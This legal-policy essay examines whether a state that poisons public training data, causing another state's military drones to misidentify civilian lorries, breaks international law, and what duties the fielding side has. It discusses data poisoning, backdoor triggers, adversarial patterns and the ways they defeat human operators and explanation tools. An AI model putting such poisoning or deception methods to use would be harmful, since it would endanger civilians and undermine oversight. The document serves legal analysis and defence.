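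The UN Charter's ban on the use of force already applied in 2027, so the question is whether the poisoning was severe enough to count as force. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to qualify, though they accept that other cyber sabotage could. They cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Many lawyers call it a use of force, but no state has done so. They also cite the Farewell Dossier of the early 1980s, in which the United States let the Soviet Union obtain sabotaged software that, on their account, led to a major pipeline disaster. State B would have a similar case if one of its drones had killed lorry drivers during a peacetime exercise in 2030, but it would still have to trace those deaths to pictures that someone uploaded three years earlier.

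Human rights law also applies in peacetime, but a state owes its duties mainly to people on its territory or under its control. State B's drivers were not on State A's territory or under its control. White adds that this law focuses on harm to individuals, which makes it a poor fit for interference with a military system, and that the victim would have to prove who was responsible. State A might owe a clearer duty to its own residents, for example if a company there trained its lorries' safety software on the same pictures.

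Corn and Jensen conclude that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and that "carefully crafted precision tools" could hold back China's AI without breaking international law. They say they are not advocating this. Their conclusion depends partly on which view of sovereignty is right. On the French and African view, breaking into a Chinese laboratory's network would be unlawful however precise the tool. Poisoning a public image collection is also far from precise, because the poisoner can't choose who downloads it.

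China also has the legal freedom they describe. Kurosaki's paradox is that the United States and Britain kept the rules loose to protect their own spying, and now have no clear legal basis for objecting if someone poisons their AI. Without a breach of law, the two countries could respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. They could not take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may take only in response to another state's breach.

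### Poisoning as covert action

Aaron Conti, the US Army lawyer who favours poisoning rivals' military models, relies mainly on American law. His Lieber Institute article proposes treating poisoning as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. The president would have to approve each operation in a formal finding and notify Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead, with technical support from the Pentagon, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

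Conti accepts that the law of war does not bind the United States in such peacetime operations, but he wants planners to use its principles as a guide. Distinction would mean poisoning models used for reconnaissance or targeting and leaving civilian systems alone. Proportionality would mean designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage.

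Approval under Title 50 determines who in Washington may authorise an operation, but not whether it is lawful under international law. The guide is also voluntary, and because the operations are secret, few people outside the government could check whether planners had followed it.

Conti's principles are stricter than they look and, if applied seriously, would rule out most poisoning of public data. State A's upload violates distinction because an aid organisation uses the same collection. It also violates proportionality, because the fault is not confined to military situations and nobody in 2027 could estimate how many striped civilian lorries would be on the roads in 2031. The principles would still allow narrower operations, such as an insider at the drone company planting a backdoor with an unusual trigger, which is close to the method Conti thinks most likely to succeed.

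Conti's account of the benefits is harder to reconcile with those principles. He expects that a rival may keep using weapons it knows are degraded, and he counts "misfires" among the advantages for the United States, but a drone that misfires may still hit someone. He recognises that the rival could then blame the United States for civilian deaths. He recommends careful targeting, ethical oversight and information campaigns prepared in advance, though the information campaigns would not protect civilians.

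### The Martens Clause

White thinks the peacetime rules leave a structural gap. He contrasts poisoning data with contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol, an older kind of sabotage that does its damage soon afterwards and has little effect on civilians. Poisoned data may do nothing for years, spread into civilian systems because developers share and reuse datasets, and be impossible to remove completely.

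The effects of poisoned training data could plausibly spread. The Israeli research institute INSS observes that people affected by poisoning may never see the manipulated material, only the output of a system that learned from it. Poisoned data can also affect weapons through repurposed commercial models, which *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes.

To fill the gap, White turns to the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers have never agreed on whether the clause is just a reminder that custom still applies or can create obligations of its own.

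White would use it to ask whether a state may corrupt data when it can foresee that doing so will undermine civilian systems or later compliance with IHL. He would consider how foreseeable the harm was, how essential the affected systems are, and whether anyone can reverse or control the damage. All three factors count against State A. It could have guessed that some civilian lorries have white stripes, aid convoys depend on the collection, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

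White sets out the orthodox view that the clause belongs to the law of war and has no effect outside armed conflict. He replies that the clause refers to "cases not covered", not to war as such, and that the International Court of Justice used it to reason about a new technology in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Neither reply is strong, because the clause also mentions civilians and combatants, a distinction that matters only in war, and the Court relied on the clause while discussing the law of armed conflict.

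White also concedes that the clause would supply no precise rules in peacetime and would not help to identify or punish a poisoner. He argues instead that poisoning exposes the weakness of a system in which whole bodies of law apply only once war starts. That is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that State A broke it. Lubin makes a similar case for *jus ante bellum*, a law governing preparation for war, and leaves open whether states should create it by treaty or by reading existing rules more broadly.

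### After the war starts

From 2031, international humanitarian law (IHL) binds both states. State B still has an attacker's duties, even though poisoned data has compromised its drones. IHL covers whatever State A does from then on, but not its earlier upload of that data.

A backdoor raises less of a timing problem than ordinary poisoning because someone has to display the trigger during the war. Israel's 2024 pager attack on Hezbollah, which Lubin cites as an example of planting capabilities in advance, is comparable. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the pagers long before, but detonating them was a separate act, and IHL applied to that act regardless of which law applied when the pagers were made. State A's false labels, by contrast, make the drones misfire without any further decision in State A.

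The result might also differ if State A had bought an expired web address listed in someone else's collection and put the pictures there, instead of uploading them to the collection. If it still ran that site in 2031, it would be supplying poisoned data during the war. Under the Draft Articles, a breach by a continuing act lasts as long as the act does. State A could not rely on having started in peacetime, though a lawyer would still have to show which wartime rule it was breaking.

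It is much less clear that State A must warn anyone or repair the damage. According to the commentary on state responsibility published by the United Nations, the duties to stop wrongful conduct and make reparation arise only if there has been a breach. If the 2027 upload broke no rule, State A owes State B neither duty. If State A had hacked the drone company instead, and the French and African view is correct, it would have owed reparation since 2027.

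A lawyer for the drivers' families might turn to another provision of the Draft Articles, which covers obligations to prevent a particular event. A state breaches such an obligation when the event happens, so the breach would fall in 2031. But the duty of constant care requires a state to take care in military operations, not to guarantee that no civilian will die. According to the ICRC's commentary, quoted by Bobenrieth and Watts, these operations include all activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". If State A's army times an advance to exploit the faulty drones, that is a military operation, and its planners have to consider the striped civilian lorries nearby. Merely keeping quiet about an old upload is hard to describe as a military operation.

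Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. This would apply to State A only if it were the attacker, and it could argue that a warning would let State B replace the model. No treaty requires a state to record the datasets it has poisoned, whereas a 1996 protocol on landmines requires the parties to record where they lay mines and to clear them, or help to clear them, once active hostilities end.

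State A's duty is clearest toward civilians under its own control. If State B's drones are flying over State A's towns, Article 58(c) requires State A to take feasible precautions. Telling local hauliers to paint over white stripes would take little effort, even if it gave State B a hint about the false pictures. Deleting those pictures in 2031 would not protect anyone from the drones already in use, because their model was trained on them in 2028. Only a warning would help the drivers in State B, and no existing rule clearly requires State A to give them one.

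## What the side that fields the weapon must do

If State A gives no warning about its false pictures, the lorry drivers' safety depends largely on State B, which can test, restrict or ground its own drones. Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, a violation by one side does not release the other from its duties toward civilians, including the duty to take precautions. State B therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that the errors are State A's fault.

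Decoys and jamming are a normal part of war, and most interference is a lawful ruse, so the side that fields the weapon usually has no violation to complain of. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures make these weapons "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict than in peacetime. A commander therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on a test range without interference will hold in battle.

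Kwik limits this responsibility to interference that the fielding side could have foreseen and identified, which may excuse that side if a backdoor was well hidden. But what an army can identify during a war depends partly on how it tested the weapon beforehand.

### Must a weapons review include a thinking opponent?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not mention countermeasures or prescribe a testing method. The ICRC's 1987 commentary limits the review to the weapon's normal or expected use, so reviewers need not imagine every way their own soldiers might misuse it.

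Any army should expect enemy deception, which is not misuse by the weapon's owner. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. A legal review should therefore cover foreseeable deception, although Article 36 leaves states room to disagree.

Ordinary tests are a poor substitute because they measure average performance. Suppose reviewers show a drone's software 1,000 civilian lorries and it mistakes five for tanks, an error rate of 0.5%. If all five had a ladder on the roof, an opponent who notices this can put ladders on other lorries, and the error rate for those lorries may approach 100%.

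The reviewers can hire a team to attack the software. If every attack fails, the result shows mainly that the weapon resists the tricks the team thought of, because a real opponent keeps looking and repeats whatever works. After 300 failed tricks, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such tricks would succeed (3 divided by 300), but the rule applies only if the team drew its tricks at random from all those the enemy might use.

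Reviewers also have to decide how much equipment to examine. The UN expert group's 2026 definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The new wording might cover a distant sensor or an analysis program that is merely able to feed data to a weapon, so that equipment could need a review under Article 36. It is unclear whether states intended this. Reviewing such equipment would make sense for guarding against interference, because an opponent may find it easier to corrupt a shared sensor than the drone that relies on it.

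### Does retraining call for a new review?

Retraining can defeat a pattern within hours, but it also changes the weapon. Suppose an army retrains its drones to recognise camouflaged tanks, and the software now finds 80 of 100 instead of 35. If its error rate on civilian vehicles also rises from 1% to 3%, the drones will strike 27 of 900 civilian vehicles instead of 9. A test that covered only camouflaged tanks would not reveal this increase.

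*Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), reasonably proposes that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or that affect its expected results. Almost any retraining of the recognition model could meet this condition, since retraining alters the weights that determine what counts as a target.

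A full legal review of every update could leave a weapon with a known fault in service for months. The original review could instead set limits for updates in advance. An update could go ahead if it passed a fixed set of tests, including tests on civilian vehicles, and changed neither the types of target nor the places where the army may use the weapon. Any other update would go back to the lawyers. The army would have to keep the test pictures separate from the training data, because poisoned data in a shared source could corrupt both.

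This solution does not work for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because the version that strikes was never tested. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly can't undergo the testing that armies require. An opponent could also poison the weapon's data during an attack by staging scenes for it to learn from.

### The American directive and British doctrine

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2012 version named enemy action among the causes of failure, and a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists lists "jamming, spoofing, decoys" and other countermeasures.

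The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It requires realistic tests against adaptive opponents who take practicable countermeasures. Showing the weapon the same ten decoys every year does not test it against an adaptive opponent, who would change them.

To guard against loss of control, the directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input. Its hardware and software must be protected against tampering and hacking in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. These rules are department policy, which the department can change without approval from Congress or foreign states.

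CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Yearly reviews would suit a policy on countermeasures, though an opponent can change its patterns much faster.

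By contrast, Britain's 2022 air power doctrine, which Lundgren and Wood quote, states that the country "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems" and does not intend to develop them. But Britain defines autonomy more narrowly than the United States. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the term for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". The Molniya drone only matches images to stored categories, so it would not have counted. If autonomy is defined that way, a promise not to build autonomous aircraft gives no guidance on how to test a simpler drone against an enemy's tricks.

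### Limits that still work when the software is wrong

The commander's hardest decision comes at activation. The ICRC argues that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. The commander must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. If soldiers reported fake radar echoes near a market yesterday, it is foreseeable that more will appear today.

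Nobody can do this for a drone that may fly anywhere and strike any target. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It notes that most autonomous weapons in service already operate under such limits. They fire at missiles, radars or warships, usually where there are no civilians and with an operator watching.

Interference weakens some of these limits more than others. Limiting the drone to attacking tanks does not protect a lorry that the software mistakes for a tank. Limiting it to an empty plain protects civilians even if its target recognition fails completely, but a spoofed drone may leave the plain without detecting the error. A time limit set by an internal clock is harder to defeat. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and disarms itself after ten minutes can travel at most about 17 kilometres while armed,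 even if its satellite receiver gives a false position.

The duty to call off a mistaken attack is hard to fulfil once nobody can contact the drone. The December 2025 draft therefore asked states to ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time, or can destroy or neutralise themselves. A weapon that is likely to be jammed should at least be able to neutralise itself, since the order to deactivate may never reach it.

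### When a known pattern defeats the drone

In the earlier example of drones searching among 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles, a threshold of 0.9 led to strikes on 70 military vehicles and 9 civilian ones. Camouflage that cuts the 70 to 35 adds no danger to civilians, but the attack achieves half as much. Civilian harm that was proportionate to destroying 70 vehicles may be excessive for 35, so the commander has to repeat the proportionality assessment.

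A pattern that attracts the drones is far more dangerous. Suppose the enemy hands out cheap tarpaulins that make the software classify a lorry as a tank, and 100 civilian drivers use them. The drones now strike 90 of these lorries and 8 of the other 800 civilian vehicles. They also strike 70 military vehicles, so the civilian share of strikes rises from 11% to 58%.

The drones' owner may be able to notice this quickly. If it inspects five wrecks at random, the chance that four or more are civilian is about 1 in 1,300 under normal conditions, but nearly 1 in 3 when the tarpaulins are in use. Even a few pictures from a reconnaissance aircraft can therefore give the owner a strong reason to investigate.

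The fielding side's legal position changes as it learns more:

| What the fielding side knows | What it should do | If it keeps launching the drones unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Take the usual precautions | The mistaken strikes alone do not make the attacks unlawful |
| Several wrecked lorries had the same tarpaulin | Investigate, and suspend launches over civilian traffic if feasible | Probably a breach of the duty to take precautions |
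| Technicians have reproduced the error, and the tarpaulins are common locally | Retrain, restrict or ground the drones | Strong case that the attacks are indiscriminate |
| The same, but the drones go only to a military airfield with no civilian traffic | Confirm that civilians are still absent | Probably lawful |

Article 51(4) of the Protocol classes an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The article sets no maximum error rate, so 58% is not a legal limit. In the third row, though, the commander knows that in this place the drones can't tell the tanks from a large group of civilian lorries. Launching the drones anyway is close to what the ICRC calls "blind firing". If the commander also knows that the civilian losses will be excessive, the launch may be a war crime.

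Even without interference, the same drones would strike more civilian than military vehicles in a town with very few tanks. The law should treat the two cases alike, because the test is whether the attacker can direct the weapon at a military objective, and the reason it can't makes no difference to the civilians who are hit.

This restriction is a real burden on the army, which might object that an enemy could ground a whole fleet with 100 tarpaulins. An enemy that deliberately endangers drivers in this way is itself breaking the law. But the army can still send the drones where there is no civilian traffic, use other weapons, or retrain the software. If it were free to continue unchanged, the drivers would suffer all the harm from a deception they had no part in.

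### Can a human operator catch the trick?

The army could also have a person approve each strike. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, defend human control as a "fail-safe" against such interference. The title refers to an experiment in which small changes to a picture of a school bus made a neural network classify it as an ostrich. They also describe a test in which an inexpensive projector changed the light on a stop sign, and the software classified it as a 30 mph speed limit sign. They argue that no human operator would mistake a school bus for an ostrich, so proper human control could prevent a disaster.

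The argument is convincing when the deception is a tarpaulin over a lorry, because an operator with a clear picture sees a lorry with an odd cover. It is much weaker when the operator depends on the same corrupted data as the machine. A false radar echo also looks real on the operator's screen, and a spoofed position shows the drone in the wrong place on the map. An operator who checks only the targets that the software proposes also won't notice the ones it has missed.

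Software that explains its choices may not solve this. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still labelled it correctly, but its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind the truck. An opponent could use the same technique to attach a plausible explanation to a wrong label, or to make operators distrust a correct label.

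Operators may also fail to check. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on those events. The participants were students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained soldiers.

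Trained soldiers have made a similar mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. People controlled the launch, but Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that Patriot crews had learned to fire early and trust the system. This happened without any tampering. Deliberate interference is more worrying because an opponent would choose the moment and the error to be as convincing as possible.

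A simple formula shows how much this matters. If the software proposes *N* false targets, the operator waves through a fraction *d* without looking, and misses a fraction *m* of those examined, the number of mistaken strikes is

*N* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*]

For the 98 civilian vehicles in the tarpaulin example, an operator who examines every picture and misses 5% of the errors would let through about 5. An operator who approves 60% without looking, and misses 5% of the errors in the rest, would let through about 61. These percentages are invented, but they show that whether operators examine the pictures can matter more than how well they see what is in them. An army that relies on people as a safeguard should therefore measure *d*, the fraction approved without examination, for example by inserting known false targets into exercises, and give operators enough time to keep it low.

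Amoroso and colleagues accept that software which only advises an operator is still open to attack, and they call for a high standard of human control because researchers keep finding new weaknesses. Their argument supports using a careful human check alongside the other precautions, but not in place of them. It also depends on the link to the operator surviving, but an opponent can jam that link while deceiving the drone.

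### Records that allow an investigation

To tell interference from an ordinary fault, an investigator needs the picture the drone recorded, the scores, the threshold, the version of the model and the navigation readings. The investigator also needs the activation order, which shows what the commander knew. Without these records, an army can blame every mistaken strike on the enemy, and its own technicians may never discover a pattern that works against the drone.

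Amoroso and colleagues support a "glass box" proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. Each weapon would automatically record and securely store evidence that a human had exercised the required control over an engagement. A treaty organisation could ask for the record if it had enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. Inspecting the weapon in advance would not be enough, because its owner could change the software afterwards.

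The glass box is meant to prove human involvement, but adding sensor data could also help it expose deception. A drone that explodes would have to transmit its record before impact, which jamming may prevent. The enemy could use the scores in any copy left in the wreckage to improve its deceptive patterns, so the drone would need to encrypt the record. For drones without a radio link, the army can at least keep an exact copy of the model and the launch settings at home and use them to reconstruct the strike from other images.

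### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2019 they endorsed a set of guiding principles, one of which is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principle is not binding, and states can follow it by considering safeguards without adopting any. It applies when they develop or acquire a weapon, so it doesn't cover what they should do when an enemy deceives one already in use.

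The December 2025 draft is longer but doesn't mention hacking, spoofing, jamming or decoys. Some of its clauses would still apply to them. It would prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, which would cover the drones in the tarpaulin example once their owner knows of the fault. It also calls for measures against automation bias and for investigations of incidents that may have broken the law. Its clause on training data fits poisoning badly because it covers only "unintended bias", and a poisoner introduces bias deliberately.

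A later draft, from July 2026, addressed the problem more directly. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the draft's requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and that states test them in "realistic and variable operational environments". A variable environment could include an enemy who changes tactics, but the American directive says this more explicitly. The ICRC regretted that the draft no longer restricted these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

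The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, shows that states reacted to it differently. The group's Dutch chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how humans should control its weapons.

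The same disagreement decided the review conference in November. A majority wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The majority gave way in the last hours, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By 3:30 on the morning of 21 November, Russia's objections had led delegates to replace "negotiate" with "elaborate" and remove a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

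The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working on "an instrument", and states will decide only at the end whether it should be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The mandate allows a clause on testing against deception or on suspending a weapon after signs of tampering. Any such clause would need consensus, so a single state could block it.
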